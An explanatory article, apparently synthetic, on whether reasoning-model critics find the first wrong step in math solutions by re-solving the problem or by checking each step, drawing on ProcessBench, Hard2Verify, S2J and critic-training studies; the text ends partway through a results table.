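# How Much of Reasoning Critics' Error-Finding Comes from Re-solving the Problem

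## What a reasoning critic does and the two ways it can find a wrong step

In research on language models, a critic is a model that judges a solution it didn't write, usually another model's worked answer to a math problem. Some critics only accept or reject the solution, while others do the harder task of finding the first wrong step. Developers use critics to filter training data, reward good reasoning during training, and check answers that no person has time to read.

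Since late 2024 the best critics have been reasoning models, which learned in training to write a long chain of working before they answer. A reasoning critic can use that working in two ways. It can re-solve the problem and judge the given solution by whether it agrees with its own. Or it can check steps, testing whether each one follows from what comes before, without working out the answer itself. A teacher marking homework sometimes uses one method and sometimes the other.

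Re-solving and step checking can lead to the same verdict, so a critic's score does not show which method it used. When a problem is too hard for the critic to solve, re-solving fails, but step checking may still work.

### Finding the first wrong step

In the usual form of the task, the critic receives a problem and a candidate solution divided into steps. The steps are numbered from 0, so "step 2" is the third step. The critic returns the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if it finds no error. The model that wrote the solution is called the generator.

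After the first error in a solution, it is no longer clear what makes a step right or wrong. Suppose one step gives x = 2 where the true value is 3, and the next step doubles x to get 4. The doubling is correct algebra, but its result is false for the problem. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave this ambiguity as their reason for scoring only the earliest error in *ProcessBench*. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) resolved it by labeling every step that rests on an earlier mistake as wrong.

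Under the first-error rule, a critic gets no credit if it skips a minor error, such as a notation mistake, and identifies the later step that invalidates the proof. Model-written proofs often contain a minor error some way before the fatal one. For this reason, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, had experts read each proof to the end and mark fatal and recoverable errors separately.

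### ProcessBench and its score

ProcessBench, which the Qwen team at Alibaba released in December 2024, has become the common benchmark for this task. It has 3,400 cases from four sources of rising difficulty: 400 from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and 1,000 each from MATH (competition problems), OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (both largely olympiad level). Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. The models divided their solutions into paragraphs very differently, so Zheng and colleagues had another model divide the text again into steps of comparable size.

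Annotators with doctoral-level mathematics then looked for the first error in each solution, and could consult the datasets' reference solutions. Errors included wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts and missing justifications. Three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, more were added, up to five in total, until three gave the same label. Annotators never reached agreement on about 30% of the solutions, and the benchmark leaves these out. Among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that were kept, the first three annotators agreed on only 47.8%. The labels are probably good, but the solutions that are hardest to judge are also the most likely to have been left out. The final set has 2,221 solutions with an error and 1,179 without.

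The score combines two rates. The acceptance rate is the share of correct solutions that the critic accepts. Location accuracy is the share of flawed solutions in which the critic names the first wrong step exactly. The score is the harmonic mean of the two: twice their product, divided by their sum. Take Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an ordinary (non-reasoning) model from September 2024, on the Omni-MATH cases. It accepted 90.9% of the correct solutions and located the error in 36.6% of the flawed ones:

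2 × 90.9 × 36.6 / (90.9 + 36.6) = 52.2

A plain average would have given 63.8. The harmonic mean penalizes critics that do much better on one measure than the other. This penalty is needed because a critic that accepts every solution finds no errors, but still has an acceptance rate of 100. With a location accuracy of 0, it would get a plain average of 50 and a harmonic mean of 0.

The ProcessBench score leaves out a third rate, the detection rate, which is the share of flawed solutions that the critic rejects, whichever step it blames. Detection can never be lower than location accuracy, and it can be much higher. *Hard2Verify* contains 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent olympiad problems, with a human label on every step. As a critic, GPT-5 rejected 93.7% of the flawed solutions but named the first wrong step in only 62.7%.

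Those two figures come from different prompts, one asking for a verdict on every step and the other for only the index of the first error. A gap remains when both are measured on the same prompt. Pandit and colleagues also took the first error from the step-by-step verdicts, and their averages imply a location accuracy of about 68% on the prompt that gave 93.7% detection. So in roughly a quarter of the flawed solutions, GPT-5 rejected the solution but picked the wrong step. A critic can detect a later failure without finding its source, which is why *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026), a later paper on the same task, treats exact location as the main measure.

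### The gain in 2024

The first ProcessBench results show the gain that needs explaining. The table averages each rate over the four sources, and the score column is the average of the four harmonic means, as Zheng and colleagues report it.

| Critic | Type | Answers per case | Location accuracy | Acceptance rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | ordinary | majority of 8 | 46 | 93 | 61.2 |
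| GPT-4o | ordinary | 1 | 54 | 73 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | reasoning | majority of 8 | 69 | 74 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | reasoning | 1 | 82 | 95 | 87.9 |

OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 26 points higher than the company's non-reasoning model GPT-4o. It located far more errors and also accepted far more of the correct solutions. Its lead grew with problem difficulty, from 14 points on GSM8K to 36 on OlympiadBench.

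The evidence from QwQ-32B-Preview, the Qwen team's early open reasoning model, is harder to interpret. Its location accuracy was 23 points higher than Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's, but its acceptance was 19 points lower, so part of its apparent advantage in finding errors is a greater readiness to find fault. Its score of 71.5 also depends on voting over eight answers. When each model gave a single answer under greedy decoding (always taking the most likely next token), the order reversed, with QwQ averaging about 49 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct about 58. Against Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a fairer match in size, QwQ was 22 points ahead with voting and 4 points ahead without. The 2024 evidence for a large gain from reasoning therefore comes mostly from o1-mini, a closed model whose full working nobody outside OpenAI could read.

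### Where critics stand in 2026

The record on ProcessBench has hardly moved. In the results table that Zhang, Jiao and colleagues published in *GPRM* in November 2026, o1-mini still has the highest score, 87.9. Their own 14-billion-parameter process reward model, a type of model trained specifically to grade steps, scores 75.8. That is good for its size, but the table omits every frontier model released after o1-mini, so it doesn't show what the best critics can do.

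On *Hard2Verify*, whose solutions are much harder to judge than ProcessBench's, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 2.5, compared with 58.0 on ProcessBench. GPT-5 had the highest first-error score on Hard2Verify in October 2025, at 69.7, and scored 75.7 when it judged every step in turn.

*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest figures on how well 2026 models find the first error in a proof. It uses 350 proofs that GPT-4o wrote for olympiad-style problems in algebra and number theory. Experts marked the first wrong step in each flawed proof. GPT-5.4, reading each proof in one pass, told valid proofs from invalid ones 88.3% of the time. It identified the first wrong step, or correctly reported that there was none, 72.3% of the time. On this second measure, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 71.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 70.9%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 48.0%.

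The paper's best result comes from a system built around GPT-5.4, rather than from the model alone. The system breaks each proof into small transitions, turns the suspicious ones into explicit claims, and tests those claims with a calculator or with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. It gave the correct exact label 81.4% of the time. This accuracy is calculated over valid and invalid proofs together, so it is not directly comparable with a ProcessBench score.

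Results on *AdvancedMathBench* are worse, partly because Kong and colleagues kept only proofs on which a screening model's repeated verdicts disagreed. The benchmark has 888 proofs, which answer undergraduate and doctoral-level questions. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones. The rejection rate fell to 55.1% when the model also had to identify the right place and the right reason. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs, but also about 62% of the invalid ones.

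Scores also show some sign of a plateau. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.4 the original *Hard2Verify* prompt for judging every step, and it scored 85.3, no better than GPT-5's earlier 85.8. These scores cover all steps, not just the first error, and a half-point difference means little on 200 solutions. The newest proprietary critics in any of these studies are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and later ones may well do better.

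The best critics of 2026 usually judge correctly whether an olympiad proof is valid, but they miss the exact step where the proof goes wrong in about a quarter of cases. They do worse at both tasks on harder proofs.

### One false identity, two ways to catch it

Zheng and colleagues print one ProcessBench case in full, and it shows the difference between the two methods well. The problem asks for the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The candidate solution, which the small model Qwen2-7B-Instruct wrote, runs as follows:

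- Step 0: cosine repeats every 360°.
- Step 1: 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2: cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).
- Step 3: cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

This leads to n = 28, which is wrong. The first wrong step is step 2. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, but that symmetry gives cos θ = cos(360° − θ). The identity in the solution is missing a minus sign.

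A re-solver first solves the problem without looking at the candidate solution. It finds that cos 208° = cos(360° − 208°) = cos 152°, so n = 152. The candidate has n = 28, so it is wrong, provided the re-solver made no mistake.

That settles the verdict, but the critic must also identify a wrong step. If the re-solver happened to take the same route as the candidate, it can compare the two chains and find where they differ. Its own working goes from cos 208° to cos 152°, while the candidate's goes from cos 208° to cos(−28°). But the re-solver may instead have noticed that 720 − 568 = 152 and finished in one line. That working never includes 208°, so it has no intermediate steps to compare with the candidate's. The re-solver then still has to go through the candidate's steps, with the small advantage of knowing that the right value is about −0.88 and that the sign flips at step 2.

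A critic that has only the mismatch can't reliably find the wrong step by guessing. Flawed solutions in the Omni-MATH part of the benchmark have 8.6 steps on average, so a random pick would be right about one time in eight.

A step checker instead starts with the first step of the solution. Steps 0 and 1 are correct. Step 2 contains a general claim, cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which the critic tests by trying a value. At θ = 30°, the left side is about 0.87 and the right side, cos 150°, is about −0.87. The claim is false, so the critic can report step 2 as the error and stop without knowing n. This method can fail too. At θ = 90°, both sides are zero, so a critic that tried only that value would have accepted the false identity.

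QwQ-32B-Preview's critique of this case used the second way. It goes through the paragraphs in order, accepts the first two, and stops at the symmetry claim. Its discussion of cosine's symmetries is a bit muddled, but it then tries θ = 30°, finds that the two sides are negatives of each other, and returns 2 without ever mentioning the number 152.

This is weak evidence because it is a single transcript, which the Qwen team picked as an illustration, and the error in the problem is unusually easy to test. The prompt may also have influenced the model. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reproduces the ProcessBench prompt, which tells the critic to review the solution "paragraph by paragraph" but neither asks it to solve the problem nor forbids it. The same paper's prompt for BIG-Bench-Mistake, an older error-finding test, does forbid it ("Do NOT solve the problem"),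 though a model may not follow that instruction in its working.

Every check involves re-solving something, in the sense that a critic has to do the subtraction to check that 568 − 360 = 208. The two methods differ in whether the critic needs a solution to the whole problem. A critic is re-solving if it derives such a solution and judges the candidate by whether the two agree, however carefully it then looks for the wrong step. It is step checking if it redoes a subtraction or tries a value in an identity, and would have reached the same verdict without knowing the final answer. A critic can do some of each within one chain of reasoning, so the question is how much of its error-finding comes from each method.

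The answer matters most for work that the critic could not have produced. Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench with scalable oversight in mind, which means supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for most people to check. If the gain since 2024 came mainly from re-solving, then better critics are mostly better solvers, and their scores on problems they can solve are weak evidence of how well they would check a proof that is beyond them. Such critics are also least needed where they work best, since one could simply have asked them for the answer. If the gain came mainly from step checking, a critic might catch a false identity in a proof that it could never have found. o1-mini's score of 87.9 on ProcessBench is consistent with either explanation, because it does not separate the problems that o1-mini could solve from those it could not.

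## The case that critics mainly solve the problem and compare

A grader without an answer key has to work out the answers first. On the re-solving view, a reasoning critic mostly uses its long reasoning to do the same, and longer reasoning helps because it gives the critic more reliable answers to compare against.

Even before looking at experiments, there is good reason to expect critics to rely mainly on solving the problem, because developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers. Solving also exposes mistakes that are hard to see on the page. If a solution to a counting problem leaves out a case, every sentence in it may still be true. A critic that reads line by line may then find no error, but one that does the count itself gets a different total. This view also fits o1-mini's lead over GPT-4o on ProcessBench, since a critic that compares solutions with more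 accurate answers of its own would both catch more errors and accept more correct solutions.

An answer key helps a critic a lot. *S2J* (Sun, Yu et al., 2025) gave models a question with one right and one wrong answer and asked them to pick the better one. The questions came from MATH and from two tests of academic knowledge, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model, chose correctly 66.7% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model of the same size, 79.4%. When the prompt also included the answer key, they scored 94.5% and 94.4%. The reasoning model's 13-point lead disappeared, as one would expect if it came from solving the problems better. But knowing the answer makes this task so easy that a lead that came from better step checking would probably have disappeared too.

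### An early finding from 2023

The idea that answers to hard questions are also hard to judge is older than reasoning models. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, October 2023) tested Google's PaLM-2 models on judging answers to grade-school math problems, coding tasks and questions about common misconceptions. For the math and misconception questions, it measured a model's certainty by sampling 64 answers and checking how much more often the most common answer appeared than the runner-up. The models judged answers more accurately on questions where they were more certain.

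In one of their examples, a shopper buys two packs of four razors at $4 a pack, with one pack free and a $2 coupon. The largest PaLM-2 model answered this problem inconsistently, giving the right answer only 0.93 times as often as the most common wrong one across its samples. The candidate solution left out the free pack and arrived at 75 cents a razor. Acting as critic, the same model pointed out the omission, worked out the correct price of 25 cents, and called the solution incorrect. Because the critique both checks a step and computes a new answer, a reader can't tell which of them led to the verdict.

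These results are now dated. The PaLM-2 models had not been trained to follow instructions or to reason at length, and their task was to judge a whole answer. Only the largest model did clearly better than guessing on the math problems, and it reached just 54% on code.

### Fifteen models that both solve and judge

Zhou, Xu and colleagues ran a much fuller test in *Variation in Verification*, first released in September 2025. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. None of the 15 models used extended reasoning in the main experiments.

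Each of the 15 models first attempted 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks, 64 times per problem. The problems covered mathematics, academic knowledge and logical reasoning about short texts. A model's share of correct attempts measures its solving ability, and the average share across all models measures how easy a problem is.

Each model then judged solutions from all 15 generators, including itself. For every problem, it judged eight solutions per generator, four right and four wrong where the samples allowed. The critic wrote an explanation and then a verdict, without seeing the correct answer. The main score, balanced accuracy, is the average of the acceptance rate and the detection rate, so a critic that guesses gets 50%.

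A solution counted as correct if its final answer was correct, even if it contained a wrong step. This scoring favors a critic that compares answers over one that checks steps, because the step checker loses credit when it rejects a solution that reached the correct answer despite a wrong step.

Over all problems together, balanced accuracy rose almost in a straight line with the critic's solving ability, though less neatly in logical reasoning than in the other two subjects. The relationship looked quite different when Zhou and colleagues separated the problems by difficulty:

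- On medium problems, which the models solved 40% to 50% of the time on average, the relationship was close to linear, with a correlation above 0.9.
- On hard problems, solved 10% to 30% of the time, accuracy in mathematics leveled off at around 65% after some early gains. In the other two subjects it hardly changed with solving ability at all.
- On easy problems, solved 80% to 90% of the time, accuracy rose steadily until the critic could solve about 90% of them. Beyond that point, small differences in solving went with large differences in judging.

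On medium problems, solving ability correlates strongly with balanced accuracy, but the slope is shallow. In mathematics, Qwen3-32B solved about 80% of the medium problems and had a balanced accuracy of about 75%, while a model that solved about 50% of them had a balanced accuracy of about 70%. This difference of about 5 points is smaller than it would be for critics that only match answers. Such a critic would accept a correct candidate exactly when its own answer was right, so a 30-point rise in solving would raise its acceptance rate for correct candidates by 30 points. Its detection rate would not fall, so its balanced accuracy would rise by at least 15 points.

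The same mismatch between solving and judging appears on hard problems. Among mathematics problems that the models solved 20% to 30% of the time, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and the older Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both were about 70% accurate as critics. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a critic needs to solve a high share of such problems before its judgments become reliable. They may be right, but a critic that only compared answers would have no such threshold, because its judgments would improve with every extra problem it solved.

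Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest problems, but their scores as critics still differed by about 10 points. Some skill other than solving must explain the difference.

These results show that good solvers tend to be good critics, but they don't fit the idea that a critic solves every problem as well as it can and then compares. Critics could still mainly solve and compare if they solve less well while judging than when simply asked for an answer. Sun and colleagues report a drop of this kind, and it could be smaller in reasoning critics, which write out far more working before a verdict. Zhou and colleagues also found that two Qwen3 models in thinking mode got better at rejecting wrong solutions as problems became easier, unlike the ordinary models.

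Critics had a balanced accuracy below 50% on the hard logical reasoning problems, worse than guessing, and this does look like an effect of re-solving. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to a "solve-and-match" strategy, in which the critic solves the problem and accepts a candidate only if their answers match. If a question has three options and the critic always picks a wrong one, it never accepts a correct candidate, so its acceptance rate is 0. A wrong candidate picks the same wrong option as the critic about half the time, so the detection rate is about 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two rates, or 25%.

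The explanation is plausible, but other critics could fail in the same way. If most models fall for a fallacy, a step checker that also falls for it will approve the fallacious step and object to the correct one.

### What critics write before the verdict

A more direct approach is to read what critics write. In one case that Zhou and colleagues print, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colors. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, and then Bob moves a random ball into hers. The problem asks for the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. This happens if Bob returns a ball of the color Alice moved. Two of the six balls in his bag have that color, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3.

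The candidate solution, from the small model Qwen2.5-3B, was correct. GPT-4o, as critic, confirmed that two of the six possible draws were favorable, but then gave the probability as 1/5 and rejected the solution. Since it had accepted the steps, the rejection almost certainly came from comparing answers. In a second case, Qwen2.5-72B described a candidate's reasoning as mostly correct but rejected it because the answer differed from its own.

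To see how common such mistakes are, Zhou and colleagues sampled 5,000 correct solutions at each level of difficulty and analyzed GPT-4o's verdicts on them. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, read GPT-4o's explanations and judged whether GPT-4o had produced a solution or claim of its own and, if so, whether it contained a mistake. For the second judgment, GPT-4.1-mini was given the correct answer and told to ignore GPT-4o's verdict. It found such a mistake in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems and in a smaller share on easier ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that these mistakes are a major cause of wrongful rejections.

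The 39.1% probably overstates how often critics re-solve the problem. The instructions for the first question count even "implicit or partial solutions" and treat any statement of what is true about the problem as a solution. QwQ-32B-Preview's test of the false cosine identity at 30° might well qualify, since it states how the two sides really compare, although the critic never solved the problem. The second question doesn't separate the methods well either, because a critic that wrongly rejects a sound solution has usually stated something false, whether it was solving the problem or checking steps.

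A critic may write out a complete solution without basing its verdict on it. It may find a bad step first and then work out the right answer to show what the step should have led to, as may have happened in the razors example. Critics may also include their own solutions just as often when they correctly accept an answer, but the analysis gives no figure for those cases. Testing whether the solution determines the verdict would require changing the critic's own answer and seeing whether the verdict changes.

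A more basic limit is that the 39.1% figure describes how GPT-4o goes wrong on correct solutions. The analysis did not examine how the model catches errors in flawed solutions, and GPT-4o is not a reasoning critic.

Changing the instructions didn't show whether critics mainly solve the problem and compare. Zhou and colleagues told Qwen2.5-72B to solve each mathematics problem first and judge by its own solution, and in a separate run told it to verify step by step. Its acceptance and detection rates followed the same broad trends under both prompts as under the original one. Either the instructions made little difference to how the model worked, or the two methods produce similar trends.

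*Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that reasoning critics sometimes try to solve the problem from scratch instead of checking the given solution, but it gives no count. Khalifa and colleagues asked QwQ-32B-Preview and three smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to check solutions from the two hardest parts of ProcessBench. They saw this behavior in some of the reasoning chains that ended without a usable verdict, and they think it probably comes from how the models were trained.

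Reasoning critics do sometimes re-solve the problem, even when the prompt asks them to verify. But Khalifa and colleagues identified re-solving as a cause of failure, in chains that lost points. It could explain why reasoning critics score well only if it also occurred in successful chains, and an observation about failures can't establish that.

### Testing the link between solving and judging

Larger and better-trained models tend to be better at most things, so their solving and judging abilities would probably rise together even if critics never solved the problem while judging. The correlation alone is therefore weak evidence for re-solving.

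Getting better at checking could also make a model better at solving. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, searched models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong". They found these phrases in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek-R1 models, but in only 1% to 2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Reasoning models check their work as they solve, so training that made them better at noticing bad steps would make them both better solvers and better critics.

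Lu and colleagues also found that whole-solution verdicts became more accurate as the critic's own solving accuracy rose, across 21 models that included these reasoning models. Critics were also more likely to accept a wrong answer from a generator whose solutions resembled their own, as measured by converting the text of the solutions into vectors. This second result is harder to explain by general ability. Re-solving explains it well, because similar models tend to make the same mistake and then agree on the wrong answer. But a critic that checked each step would also miss the mistake if it had the same blind spot, so the result doesn't prove that critics re-solve the problem.

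Comparing one model's verdicts on problems it can and can't solve holds its general ability fixed. Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026) made this comparison on 800 ProcessBench cases in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*. GPT-4's and GPT-5's verdicts were right 34 to 46 percentage points more often on problems the models had solved than on problems they hadn't.

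Those figures deserve little weight because the scoring was probably faulty. The study reports that GPT-5 solved only 30.5% of the MATH problems and located 7.4% of the errors in their solutions, yet GPT-5 found most of the first errors in the much harder *Hard2Verify*. In one of the study's examples, GPT-4 described the annotated error correctly but called it step 3 instead of step 2, perhaps because it counted from 1 instead of 0.

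The mix of correct and flawed candidates also complicates the comparison between solved and unsolved problems. GPT-5 judged 87.4% of the correct MATH solutions accurately but almost none of the flawed ones, so its accuracy on any group of problems depends mainly on how many of the candidates are correct. Its accuracy was 70.5% on solved problems and 24.6% on unsolved ones. Even if solving didn't help, this gap would appear if about 79% of the candidates were correct in the first group and 21% in the second. The real split may be less extreme, but easier problems tend to have more correct solutions.

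Every case in *S2J* pairs one right answer with one wrong one, which avoids the problem of the mix of right and wrong answers. Sun and colleagues report how often each model solves a question, how often it picks the right answer, and how often it picks the wrong one despite having solved the question. A model's accuracy on the questions it failed to solve can be calculated from these figures. On MMLU-Pro, for example, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved 72.7% of the questions and judged 75.5% of those correctly, or 54.9% of all questions. It judged 70.9% of all questions correctly, so the other 16.0% must come from the 27.3% it failed to solve, which is an accuracy of about 59% on those questions.

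| Questions | Critic | Accuracy on solved questions | Accuracy on unsolved questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (ordinary) | 76% | 59% |
| MMLU-Pro | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (reasoning) | 83% | 60% |
| GPQA | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (ordinary) | 63% | 51% |
| GPQA | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (reasoning) | 75% | 42% |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (ordinary) | 75% | 68% |
| MATH | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (reasoning) | 93% | 93% |

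On the two knowledge tests, the reasoning model solves more questions and is a better judge of those it solves, but it is no better on those it fails. The re-solving view predicts this pattern. On MATH, by contrast, the model judges solved and unsolved problems equally well.

That exception rests on only 45 unsolved problems, and a model that solves 91% of MATH may fail a problem once and then solve it while judging. In the knowledge tests, the questions that the reasoning model fails are probably harder than those that the ordinary model fails, which could hide a real improvement in checking. More generally, comparing a model with itself controls for the model's ability but not for the difficulty of the problems, and hard problems may simply have solutions that are hard to check.

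Changing a model's training comes closer to testing whether solving the problem helps it judge. Sun and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small ordinary model. Before training, it picked the correct one of two answers 56.7% of the time. Accuracy fell to 53.4% when the model was rewarded only for correctly solving the question before judging. It rose to 62.5% when only the right verdict was rewarded, and to 65.5% when both were.

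The last 3 points of the gain are the best evidence here that a critic's own solution contributes to its verdict. With both rewards, the model also misjudged fewer of the questions it could solve, 21.1% compared with 30.4% when Sun and colleagues rewarded only the verdict. But rewarding only the solution did not improve the model's judging, perhaps because the model had no reason to use its solution when it chose between the answers. Most of the gain, 5.8 of the 8.8 points, came with the reward for verdicts alone, which a model can earn by solving the question or by checking the answers it was given.

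## The case that critics check steps without solving the problem

A reader who could not have written a proof may still notice that one of its lines divides by zero. On the step-checking view, reasoning critics find most errors this way, and long reasoning helps because it gives them room to test each step properly. This view would also explain why a small model became a slightly worse judge when Sun and colleagues rewarded it only for solving the question.

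### Why checking can be easier than solving

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei makes the general argument that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve, which he calls the asymmetry of verification. A Sudoku, for example, takes a long time to fill in, but anyone can check a finished grid quickly.

Wei also names tasks where the asymmetry disappears or reverses. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. He writes that a proposed answer to a competition math problem is trivial to check if you have the answer key, but a critic on ProcessBench doesn't have one. It can sometimes substitute the answer back into the problem, as with the cosine equation, but when the answer is a count of arrangements, there is no equation to substitute it into.

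The asymmetry for final answers therefore does not carry over to most of mathematics. The better argument for step checking is that a critic receives a whole solution, not just an answer. A solver has to search many possible approaches for one that works, while a critic can check the small claim in each step of the solution. One counterexample refutes a false general claim, as θ = 30° did for the false cosine identity. The advantage is greatest for flawed solutions, because a critic can reject a solution after finding one bad step but must check every step to accept it.

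Khalifa and colleagues print a transcript in which a critic used both methods, with opposite results. The critic was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model from January 2025. The problem asks for the value of an infinite continued fraction:

1 + 1/(1 + 2/(1 + 1/(1 + 2/(1 + …))))

The candidate solution called this value x, so that x = 1 + 1/(1 + 2/x), and multiplied both sides by 1 + 2/x. The critic redid the multiplication, got x + 2 = 2 + 2/x, and saw that the candidate's result had an extra term. It correctly concluded that step 6 was wrong.

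Then it computed the fraction numerically as a check and got about 2.414, which disagreed with the √2 that followed from its own equation. The correct value is √2, but the critic went back and forth between the two numbers and never reached a verdict. Khalifa and colleagues chose this transcript to illustrate a failure, so it is weak evidence of how often critics work this way. Step checking did find the error here, though, and the attempt to solve the problem kept the critic from reaching a verdict.

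### Three models judging their own proofs

In October 2025, Pandit and colleagues directly compared solving with checking. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all reasoning at length, judge the steps of their own Hard2Verify solutions. On all but a few problems, the model judged a larger share of the steps accurately than it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues conclude that checking tends to be easier than solving, and that a critic may not need to be as strong as the best generators.

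The two shares are not really comparable. A critic that accepts every step is right about the steps the generator got right, so it matches the generator's score without checking anything. A critic beats that score if it rejects more wrong steps than correct ones. Across the whole benchmark, 58.1% of the steps are correct, so that is the score for accepting every step. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an ordinary model, caught only 10% of the wrong steps, but its acceptance and detection rates imply that it judged about 61% of all steps correctly.

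The comparison also depends on the unit being scored. The generators got only 42 of the 200 whole solutions (21%) correct throughout, so a critic that rejected every solution would be right 79% of the time.

Separate rates for correct and wrong steps are more informative, because a general tendency to accept or reject steps could not make both rates high. Over the solutions of all three generators, GPT-5 accepted 94.4% of the correct steps and rejected 78.7% of the wrong ones. The second figure slightly overstates its ability to find errors. Every step that rests on an earlier error counts as wrong, so a critic that finds the first error can reject the steps that depend on it without examining them. GPT-5 can clearly tell good steps from bad ones in hard proofs, but the rates don't show how. Many of these problems have no final answer to compare, but a critic could still write its own proof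 first and look for differences.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts on its own work look more like re-solving. It accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions but 85% of those in GPT-5's, and it caught errors least often in its own solutions. A critic that solved the problem again would tend to repeat its original argument, including its mistakes. However, GPT-5 also caught errors least often in Gemini's solutions, so those errors may be harder to spot.

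Pandit and colleagues also varied how long the critics reasoned. Raising the reasoning setting from low to high increased the step-level score of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, from 61.5 to 74.6, and that of the smaller gpt-oss-20B from 59.7 to 70.9. A majority vote over as many as 16 short judgments from gpt-oss-20B made no meaningful difference. The researchers suggest that checking is sequential work, in which a critic gains more from thinking longer about each step than from repeating a short judgment.

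This fits the step-checking view, but re-solving could produce the same result. If a model fails to solve an olympiad problem in a short attempt, 16 short attempts may all fail too, while a longer one might succeed.

### Training a fixed model to criticize

If step checking is a separate skill, developers should be able to train it without making a model better at solving problems. Two projects from 2025 trained existing models to write critiques.

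Khalifa and colleagues built ThinkPRM from four reasoning models. They had QwQ-32B-Preview criticize solutions from PRM800K, an OpenAI dataset in which people labeled the individual steps of model-written solutions. They kept 1,000 critiques that matched the human label on every step, about 8,000 labels in total, and fine-tuned the four models on these critiques. The table gives F1 scores, a standard measure of accuracy, for accept-or-reject verdicts on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench. The critics didn't have to locate the error, so these scores aren't comparable with the usual ProcessBench scores.

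| Critic | Problems | Untrained, asked for a yes/no verdict | Untrained, asked for the first error and a verdict | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | OlympiadBench | 72.8 | 77.7 | 87.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Omni-MATH | 67.8 | 76.6 | 85.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | OlympiadBench | 50.6 | 65.4 | 73.1 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Omni-MATH | 55.5 | 69.0 | 73.2 |

The paper's main comparison, against the yes/no prompt, shows gains of 14 to 23 points. Asking the untrained models for the first error as well reduces the gains to 4 to 10 points.

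Some of the improvement may also come from giving a usable verdict more often. With the yes/no prompt, the untrained 14-billion-parameter model gave no usable verdict in 13% to 19% of cases because it looped, ran out of space or used the wrong format. After training, this happened in about 2% of cases. The drop is nearly as large as the model's gain over the yes/no prompt. But QwQ's score improved even though its unusable outputs on OlympiadBench rose from 8% to 15%.

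A further experiment is better evidence for step checking. Khalifa and colleagues trained one 1.5-billion-parameter critic on critiques that judged every step correctly, and another on critiques selected only for a correct verdict on the whole solution. A critique that re-solves the problem can reach the correct verdict without judging the steps well. The second critic had almost twice as many training examples but was substantially worse at guiding another model's search for solutions, so learning from correct judgments of steps evidently helped. Requiring every step to be judged correctly probably also removed more bad critiques of every kind, so the result doesn't completely isolate step checking.

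Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCritic*, started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model that is a weak critic. They had the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct criticize each step of a solution, then either criticize the step again from another angle or look for flaws in the first critique. They merged the two into one long critique and trained the small model on about 4,500 of these. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on PRM800K, rewarding it only when it named the first wrong step or correctly reported that there was none.

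The model's average score over six test sets, four of them the parts of ProcessBench, rose from 34.1 to 54.1 after the first stage and to 67.1 after the second. Here the critic does have to locate the error. The separate rates on ProcessBench, in percent, show where the gain came from:

| Problems | Location accuracy before | Location accuracy after | Acceptance rate before | Acceptance rate after |
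|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 29.0 | 60.9 | 82.4 | 94.3 |
| MATH | 23.2 | 64.3 | 86.0 | 84.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 15.0 | 52.3 | 86.4 | 72.9 |
| Omni-MATH | 15.4 | 48.0 | 80.9 | 71.0 |

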